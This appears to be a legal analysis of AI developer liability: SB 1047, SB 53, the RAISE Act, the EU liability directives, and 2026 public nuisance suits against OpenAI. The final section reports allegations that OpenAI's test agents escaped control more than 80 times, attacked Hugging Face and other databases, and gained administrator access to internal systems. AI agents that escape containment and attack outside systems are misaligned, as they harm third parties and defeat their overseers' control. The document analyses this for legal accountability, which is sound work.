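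From 2026, the state could have sought a penalty for a violation that caused any death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, even if no critical harm had occurred. SB 1047 would therefore have allowed a penalty after a near-miss, though a $10 million penalty is a small fraction of the $20 billion that Weil's formula produced in an earlier example.

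The final text's penalty power was narrower than that of the June version, which let the state seek penalties without showing any harm or threat. But the power to seek court orders seems to have grown. According to the committee's summary, the June version allowed injunctions and shutdown orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text let the attorney general seek an injunction over any violation. A developer that failed to publish a protocol could have faced a court order immediately, but no penalty until the failure hurt or endangered someone.

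### Contracts and subsidiaries

A developer might try to avoid liability by making customers promise to cover its losses. SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill, or that shifted this liability to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products. Unlike the similar clause in the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, this clause would not have threatened ordinary liability insurance, because an insurer does not take on the risk in exchange for access to a model.

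SB 1047 also addressed the risk that a company would train its model through a subsidiary with almost no assets. It would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. This would have been useful against one kind of judgment-proof developer, but only in suits under the bill. Families suing for negligence would have had to rely on California's general law on when a parent company is liable for its subsidiary.

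### What the bill added to negligence law

People harmed by a frontier model could already sue its developer for negligence in California. SB 1047 preserved that right and gave victims no new right to sue. Wiener argued that existing tort law was much broader than his bill, because anyone harmed could use it.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the bill created new civil liability. It was right about the penalties and the orders to shut down a model, which go beyond what a negligence claimant can normally get. It also argued that existing liability was limited, because contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. This limit matters much less in a catastrophe such as an epidemic, because the people killed would generally have no contract with the developer.

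The bill would also have given victims better evidence. Developers would have had to publish their protocols, with redactions to protect safety and trade secrets, and keep the full version until five years after the model was withdrawn. They would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to that model. In the Chicago case, the families could have compared the developer's promises with its test records and with its rivals' protocols.

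A developer's breach of SB 1047 might have helped plaintiffs prove negligence. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. The developer would then have had to show that it acted reasonably despite the breach.

When the attorney general sued, the court had to consider:

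- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was better or worse than the protocols for comparable models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk

None of these factors was conclusive. A judge in a private suit could well have used the same factors, and a developer could have cited a good protocol in its defence. A weak protocol would have counted against a developer even if the developer followed it perfectly. SB 1047 thus avoided a problem with Illinois's SB 3444, under which a developer would be safest if it promised very little.

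### Anthropic's letters

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it would support SB 1047 only with substantial changes. It wanted the bill to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes instead of having the state judge their safety plans in advance. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so a state agency could easily require the wrong ones.

In its letter, Anthropic compared a model with a laptop. A court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. But developers can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought they should have to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

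The August amendments adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or neglected protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties required harm or a threat, but injunctions did not |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but another agency took some of its powers |
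| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Count fine-tuning as a new model above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a computing threshold |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Still 72 hours |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Rejected |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |

Anthropic's approach has the weakness Shavell identified, since a developer cannot pay for the worst catastrophes. An injunction before release can stop a dangerous model even if its developer has little money, but Anthropic remained wary of the attorney general's power to seek one.

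On August 21, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It said the bill clarified tort law so that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse. That slightly overstates the bill's effect, because the bill did not directly change the rules for private suits.

### The opponents' claims

The final text of SB 1047 required the state to prove a violation, and its definition of critical harm excluded harm that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other business groups told Newsom that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability", which the text does not support. They compared a developer to an engine maker that automatically pays for any dangerous car built with its engine. They also suggested that the bill demanded a guarantee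 of safety, which it did not.

The bill's critics had a stronger argument when they said that a developer could be liable after someone else modified its model. But a company that spent enough on fine-tuning became the developer of the new version. Read literally, the bill did not count a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as a "derivative" of the original. This was probably a drafting mistake, because removing a model's refusals is cheap. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, since the bill required the developer's tests to address later modifications.

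In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, predicted that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for downstream misuse. Wiener promised to exempt developers from liability for heavily fine-tuned versions of their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The final bill did this through the fine-tuning thresholds and required a shutdown switch only for models the developer still controlled.

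Lofgren's prediction is plausible for models that could help cause mass casualties, but less so for the many models that fell below the thresholds or posed no unreasonable risk.

Mozilla and the open-source developers EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly asked for responsibility to reflect each company's ability to cause or prevent harm. The bill put duties on developers and cloud providers but not on companies that only used a model. If a power company carelessly connected a model to its control room, only other laws would have applied to the power company. This supports the request for a more balanced division of responsibility.

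Meta complained in June about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. That was a fair criticism of the reasonable assurance wording. Lofgren went further, saying that developers would have to follow voluntary guidance that nobody had written yet. The final text required them only to consider such guidance.

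Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. It counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning an already covered model, and the developers had trained these models from scratch. The firm also said start-ups it funded had raised well over $100 million for training, but a company could raise that much without spending it all on one model. The firm was right that the version it criticised set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the August amendments added one.

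OpenAI (2024) argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, because biological and nuclear threats concern national security and a patchwork of state laws could drive engineers out of California. It made no argument about liability. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the company had not criticised a single provision. This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state agencies enforcing the rules, though it had not explained why the duties themselves were wrong.

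Eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, calling it "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The bill did focus on extreme harm, but other bills can deal with everyday harm, so this is a weak reason to reject it. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that Californians could still download a dangerous model that a developer published in another state. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that developers would escape the law by leaving California. The text did not limit the law to companies based there, although a court might have refused to apply it to conduct with little connection to the state.

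Supporters doubted that Congress would act. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, was surprised that members of a gridlocked Congress were obstructing a state law (Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*). The Assembly committee said the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. That made the bill less burdensome, but much of its benefit would have come from enforcing promises companies had already made.

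### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give people a false sense of security. This is a good objection because no agency could have removed the bill's $100 million minimum. The liability provisions were not among his reasons for the veto.

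His second objection was that SB 1047 would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This objection is less persuasive for catastrophic misuse, because a model that most customers use for basic tasks can still help one of them attack a power grid.

Newsom also said that regulation should follow from an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. Wiener complained in his office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called it "patently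 absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on AI regulation, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to fit its findings, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and enforcement by the attorney general. It dropped the duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and the rules on contracts and subsidiaries. It also gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had requested in 2024.

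A large developer can owe a penalty under SB 53 if it fails to publish required documents, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The amendments also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, so developers may report fewer near-misses to the state.

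New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its penalties matched those SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the penalties.

| | First violation | Later violations |
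|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, for a model that cost $100 million | up to $10 million | up to $30 million |
| SB 53 | up to $1 million | up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed | up to $10 million | up to $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | up to $1 million | up to $3 million |

Neither law lets victims sue a developer for breaching it, but victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims and cite the developer's published framework as evidence. SB 53 shares a weakness with Illinois's SB 3444, since the state cannot penalise a developer merely for publishing a framework that commits it to little. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, compared with the $100 million that SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train.

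The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, while SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026. In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. If a court accepted that kind of defence, developers would have a reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

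## The EU AI Liability Directive from proposal to withdrawal

The laws California and New York passed after SB 1047 gave victims no new way to sue. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made existing lawsuits easier to win by helping injured people get evidence and prove causation. It withdrew the proposal three years later, before the European Parliament voted on it. People harmed by AI in Europe now have to rely on national tort law and a new directive on defective products.

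### The missing evidence

Each EU country has its own tort law, and most claims require proof of fault, meaning intent or carelessness. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) argued that AI can make fault excessively difficult or even impossible to prove, because the claimant cannot see how a developer's conduct led to a system's behaviour.

Suppose an AI system that controls the pressure in a town's gas network raises it far too high, and the explosion injures a resident. She suspects that the developer never tested the system with a broken sensor, but only the developer has the test records. The EU's AI Act, a safety law that the Commission had proposed in 2021, would require developers of high-risk systems like this one to keep such records, but it would not give injured people a right to see them. An American claimant could demand the records after suing, but courts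 in most EU countries let claimants demand much less.

### Getting the records

Article 3 would have let the baker use a court to get the evidence, even before she decided whether to sue:

1. She asks the developer for its sensor tests, and it refuses.
2. She asks a court to order disclosure, with enough evidence to make her claim plausible. An engineer's report that a sensor failed just before the explosion might be sufficient.
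3. The court orders only what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets. She might get the sensor tests but not all the training data. The court can also order the developer to preserve its logs.
4. If she sues and the developer still disobeys the order, the court presumes that it breached the duty of care that the records would have helped to prove.

The developer could have rebutted that presumption with other evidence. Its refusal in the first step would not have counted against it, so it could have safely made her go to court. She could also have sought records from the gas company that used the system.

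This would have helped people with a good case and little money. But Article 3 covered only high-risk systems, a category defined mainly by a system's intended use. A frontier model that answers questions on any subject would usually have fallen outside that category, even if its capabilities were dangerous.

### Presuming the causal link

Suppose the records show that the developer never ran the test. The baker would still have to prove that this omission led to the dangerous command. Article 4 would have let the court presume that link if she met three conditions:

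- The developer had breached a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage. Skipping a safety test would count, but failing to file a form would not.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the system did.
- The system's command had caused the explosion.

The developer could defeat the presumption by showing that the system would have passed the test anyway. It could also avoid the presumption by showing that the baker had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. This gave the developer a reason to disclose more. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

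Article 4 would have been more useful to victims of an AI accident than to victims of misuse. The Commission excluded cases where the AI system only gave information or advice and a person who took it into account caused the harm. In the laboratory case, the technician followed the model's wrong heating time, so the directive would not have helped the colleague's family. It probably would not have helped the families in the airport case either, because the attacker used the model's advice to make the virus himself.

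The Commission reasoned that AI does not make causation harder to prove when a person causes harm by acting on an AI system's advice. This is unconvincing for a bioweapon attack, where the victims' families would still have to prove that the advice made the attacker more capable.

### No strict liability or compulsory insurance

Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, a claimant would still have lost if the developer had taken reasonable care. The directive would have created no strict liability, no duty to insure and no new duties of care. It also would have left each EU country to define fault and decide which losses a claimant could recover.

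The European Parliament had wanted more. In October 2020 it passed a resolution, led by the German conservative Axel Voss, that called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. However, the draft law attached to the resolution capped compensation for deaths and injuries at €2 million per incident, shared among the victims. If an accident killed 200 people, that would be €10,000 each. The scheme would have made small claims easier to win but removed most of the liability for a catastrophe.

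The Commission considered strict liability and compulsory insurance for especially risky uses of AI. In its consultation, consumer groups, academics and members of the public strongly supported both measures, but most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission proposed to review the question five years after countries put the directive into effect, explaining that AI products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely available. This explanation was reasonable in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, but it would be hard to defend now.

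According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a September 2024 study by the Parliament's research service recommended broadening the law to cover general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems. The study also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each country has to write a directive into its own law. Extending the rules to general-purpose AI would have fixed the main problem with Article 3 for victims of frontier models.

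### The withdrawal

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Its *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), an annex to its annual work programme, gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" and left open the possibility of a new proposal or a different approach. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said that some of the listed proposals had been stuck for years and that the Commission doubted they would progress in 2025.

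This was a little unfair to the Parliament, which had paused its work until the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Voss, who was leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, had just begun to consult companies and planned a final vote for February 2026. *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would benefit only big technology companies and leave start-ups facing 27 national legal systems. He had a point about victims' access to evidence. But the 27 systems would have remained under the directive, because it would have changed only some rules of proof and let countries keep rules more favourable to claimants.

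Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave a different reason in April. She told Voss's committee that the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its digital rules before proposing new ones, according to Euronews (2025). This is a weak argument against a liability law because the AI Act does not compensate anyone, as the Commission had pointed out in 2022.

Two days before Virkkunen spoke, the consumer organisation BEUC and five civil society groups asked for new rules that did not require proof of fault. They argued in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) that ordinary people could rarely prove fault in an AI case, and that liability rules would impose no compliance costs before a product reached the market because they apply only after harm. That understates the cost to developers, which would have to pay for insurance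 and legal advice, but such costs are not a good reason to leave victims unable to prove their claims.

Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have contributed, but the proposal was already in trouble. In May the Parliament's consumer protection committee rejected it by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Voss's own committee then voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal, as MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reports. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October in *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

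The argument over liability rules revived in 2026 after AI agents caused harm during testing. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, then discussed the case for a new law with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Later in October, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were divided over whether to bring liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

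### The new Product Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a second directive on the same day in 2022, and the EU adopted it in October 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that did not clearly cover software. Under the new directive, manufacturers, including AI developers, are liable for defective products even if they were careful, and software is a product whether people download it or use it over the internet.

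The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording would have started them a day later, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Older models stay under the 1985 rules unless their developers substantially modify them. Most frontier developers replace their models within months, so this gap in the new rules' coverage will shrink quickly, except for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

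Member states also had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Austria looked certain to be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, the government had not yet sent parliament a bill. Until national law contains a directive, one private party generally cannot enforce it against another. An Austrian victim would therefore have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

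Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, its foreseeable uses and its ability to learn after release. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The baker would therefore have a strong claim against the developer of the gas system without having to prove that the developer was careless.

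She could also get evidence more easily in one respect than under the withdrawn proposal, because disclosure is available for any product, not just high-risk AI. But the directive guarantees disclosure only after she has sued. If the developer failed to disclose required evidence, the court would presume a defect. It would also presume one if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

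If the case was so technical that she faced excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure, she would only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the explosion, was likely. The court would then presume what she had shown to be likely, unless the developer rebutted the presumption. This covers much of what Article 4 would have done for injured individuals.

The baker could recover her medical costs, the income she lost while injured and the cost of repairing her flat. She could not recover the value of her commercial oven, because the directive excludes property used only for work. A neighbouring café could not recover sales it lost while the street was closed, because only natural persons can claim compensation and the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

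Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's liability under these rules, which is an important change for catastrophic harm. Germany used to limit it to €85 million for all the deaths and injuries caused by the same defect. If 5,000 people had died, that would have been €17,000 each. Member states also could not apply a cap like Trout's to these claims.

### Defects nobody could discover

A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available. What its own engineers knew is irrelevant. If a university had published a way around the model's safeguards, the developer could not avoid liability by saying its staff had missed the paper.

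The defence is also harder to use for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the test covers knowledge that emerged while the developer controlled the model. If researchers found the weakness six months after release, the developer would have to fix it.

A court would find it harder to classify a completely new trick. The developer would say the defect was the model's weakness to that particular trick, which nobody could have found. Victims would answer that the defect was the model's general weakness to tricks, which every developer knows about. If courts accepted the developer's argument, the defence would excuse many of the failures that make frontier AI dangerous.

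Member states can remove the defence for specific types of product if they can justify it in the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products under the old directive. A country that wanted stricter liability for frontier models could remove the defence for them without a new EU law, though victims would still need to prove a defect.

### An attack on a power grid

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find a flaw in the software that controls a regional power grid. The gang shuts the grid down for five days in January. Some people who depend on medical equipment at home die, pipes freeze and burst, and factories close. Assuming that the victims can prove a defect and causation, the directive would treat their losses as follows:

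| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Yes |
| Burst pipes in a private home | Yes |
| A freelancer's laptop, used for work and films | Yes |
| Work files on that laptop | No |
| The grid company's damaged transformers | No |
| A factory's lost production | No |
| Wages of uninjured workers sent home | No |

If households lost €300 million, the grid company €700 million and other businesses €5 billion, the directive would cover only 5% of the total. That would leave a serious gap in deterrence, because the businesses' losses are just as real.

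Victims with recoverable losses would have their best claim against the maker of the grid's control software. A product can be defective because it is vulnerable to hackers, and a criminal's use of the flaw does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Electricity is also a product. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court held a grid operator liable for a power surge that damaged household appliances. A surge during the attack might support a similar claim, but a blackout is harder to treat as a defect in the electricity because none was supplied.

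The claim against the frontier developer would be less certain. Information is not a product under the directive, so the developer would argue that its model had only supplied information about a flaw. That argument would be much weaker if the model had carried out the attack itself. In either case, the victims could argue that the model was defective because it lacked adequate safeguards.

The developer would also argue that the public cannot expect a general-purpose tool to resist every determined criminal. The AI Act might help the victims, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a court treated this as a mandatory product safety requirement, a breach could create a presumption that the model was defective. The developer of an open-weight model might avoid the directive entirely, because free open-source software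 is exempt unless a company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A court would have to decide whether giving away a model to attract customers counts as commercial activity.

The grid company and the factories would have to use national tort law. French law can compensate purely financial loss if the loss is certain and the defendant's fault directly caused it. German law generally does not compensate such loss when it results from carelessness. In cases where builders had cut power lines, German courts refused to compensate a factory that had only stopped work, but did compensate a poultry farm whose eggs had spoiled in the incubator.

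The withdrawn directive could have helped businesses prove fault, since it covered claims by companies as well as individuals, for any loss that national law recognised. But in this case it would probably have helped them little if the gang had only followed the model's advice. It would have been more useful if an agent had attacked the grid by itself.

A successful claim against a bankrupt developer would still be worth little. The new directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. Member states may choose to set up schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate people whom an insolvent manufacturer cannot pay.

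## Public nuisance suits against AI developers

A court can order an AI developer to stop doing something dangerous even if the developer is bankrupt and can't pay damages. In the United States, governments can ask for such an order by suing over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Florida and California each filed a public nuisance suit seeking such an order against OpenAI in 2026.

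### What a government has to prove

Blocked roads and polluted rivers are the classic public nuisances. The rules vary by state, but California's are typical. The government must show that the defendant created or helped create a condition that interferes with a public right, and that the condition affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial, and it must also be unreasonable, meaning that the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct.

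A private person can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. Otherwise one blocked road could lead to thousands of lawsuits. This rule is a problem for a Hawaii resident who asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he alleged harm to Hawaii's whole economy, culture and safety, and OpenAI moved to dismiss the case. A government sues on behalf of the public, so it doesn't need to show that it or any particular person was injured.

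If the government wins, the court can order the defendant to stop the conduct and to abate the nuisance, meaning to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. Some state statutes add penalties. Abatement money does not compensate anyone for past injuries.

These remedies let a court act before a danger becomes a disaster, by ordering a precaution that a developer would otherwise skip because it could never pay for most of the harm. Because the state isn't asking for compensation, it also avoids the rule against claims for purely financial loss, which could defeat a negligence claim by Hugging Face.

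But the state has to learn about the danger in time. It knows about most escapes by AI agents only because developers disclosed them.

### The lead paint case

Since the 1990s, governments have tried to extend public nuisance to dangerous products. In 2000, Santa Clara County, California, sued companies that had made lead paint, and nine other cities and counties joined the case. In 2014, a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing lead paint in homes.

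An appeal court upheld most of that decision in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). It held the companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for the inside of homes while knowing it could poison children. Merely making and selling the paint would not have been enough. The court excluded homes built after 1950 from the fund because it found too little evidence linking the promotion to them. The trial judge then cut the fund to $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

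The governments did not have to prove which company's paint was on which wall. That could be very useful to plaintiffs after an AI disaster to which several models might have contributed. The court also treated safe housing as a public right, even though each child was poisoned in a private home, and it did not require that the companies still control the paint. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar lawsuit in 2008 because it took the opposite view on both points.

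### The opioid cases

In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over its misleading marketing of opioid painkillers. The state's highest court reversed the order in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). It held that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that the company could not control how people used the pills after it sold them, and that manufacturers might otherwise remain liable for their products forever. It also thought public nuisance should address local problems rather than broad policy questions.

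In 2024, Ohio's highest court rejected a public nuisance claim for a much narrower reason. The two counties that brought it had won $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. The court held that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products, so it did not have to decide whether the pharmacies had endangered the public. Because the ruling rests on that statute, it has little bearing in states without a similar one.

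Courts in California have reached different results in public nuisance suits over opioids. In 2021 a state judge ruled against three counties and the city of Oakland because they had not shown how many harmful prescriptions resulted from misleading marketing rather than legitimate medical decisions. The next year, a federal judge in San Francisco held Walgreens liable because its pharmacists had filled thousands of suspicious prescriptions without checking them properly. Walgreens later settled with San Francisco for $230 million.

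Opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, including $26 billion from Johnson & Johnson and three distributors. They faced thousands of lawsuits, and a few defeats could have cost them billions, so many settled even though the public nuisance theory was doubtful. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, calls the theory "completely unprincipled" and argues (ATRA 2025) that it lets claimants avoid proving fault or causation. This is a fair worry about settlements, but the lead paint companies lost at trial only after the governments proved that the companies had known of the danger and contributed to it.

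### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

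The public right at stake is essentially the safety of the computer systems people rely on. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

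According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also describes attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that store health information, as well as an incident in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI. The total is good evidence that OpenAI's containment kept failing, but it doesn't mean there were 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because an agent can escape control without attacking an outsider.

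Bonta's second claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for (Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026)). This claim does not require proof of interference with a public right, so California could win it even if the public nuisance claim fails.

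The state wants orders to end the unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, along with restitution and any profits from the violations. It is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants under the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation:

| If each of these is a violation | Number | Total from both defendants |
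|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| Hostile action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Californian who saw a misleading safety claim | 1 million, for example | $5 billion |

A California trial judge used the last method in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, counting each misleading communication separately, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties. The largest penalties against OpenAI may therefore be for its statements about its safety, even though the way it ran its tests created the danger.

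### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has so far responded through the press, where its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to "single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint alleges that the company did not substantially comply with a subpoena served on September 30.

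OpenAI also says the July incident did not affect customer data or interrupt any service. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that customers use. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

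Pusateri's objection is a weak legal defence, since a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing to other factories. But an order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals. Four nonprofits have tried to solve this by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says several of the companies have been investigating cyberattacks and similar events, which eventually numbered in the thousands. The nonprofits did not plead public nuisance, which would have required them to show a special injury.

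### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Four of the ten counts accuse the defendants of deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Two counts allege negligence, two product liability, one fraud, and one public nuisance.

Florida is seeking damages, court orders, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, according to PPC Land (2026). The state's Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Personal liability could deter other executives more than a penalty their company can easily pay.

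Florida's nuisance claim is about ChatGPT, which millions of people already use, so it depends less than California's on harm that hasn't happened yet. But it is much closer to the opioid cases. OpenAI can also cite *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which a Florida appeals court rejected a public nuisance suit against gun makers, partly because the county was trying to regulate guns through the courts. Florida would answer that OpenAI, unlike a gun maker, still controls its product after people start using it.

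Free speech may be another obstacle. Robert Rabin, a law professor quoted by Stanford Law School, said that public nuisance suits against social media companies raise significant First Amendment issues that earlier mass litigation did not. A suit over what a chatbot tells people would likely raise them too. California hardly faces this problem, because breaking into a computer is not protected speech.

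On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse it of making false claims about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle child safety claims.

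Some of the eight states also raise catastrophic risks. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that they were aligned with human values.

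### Whether a risk is enough

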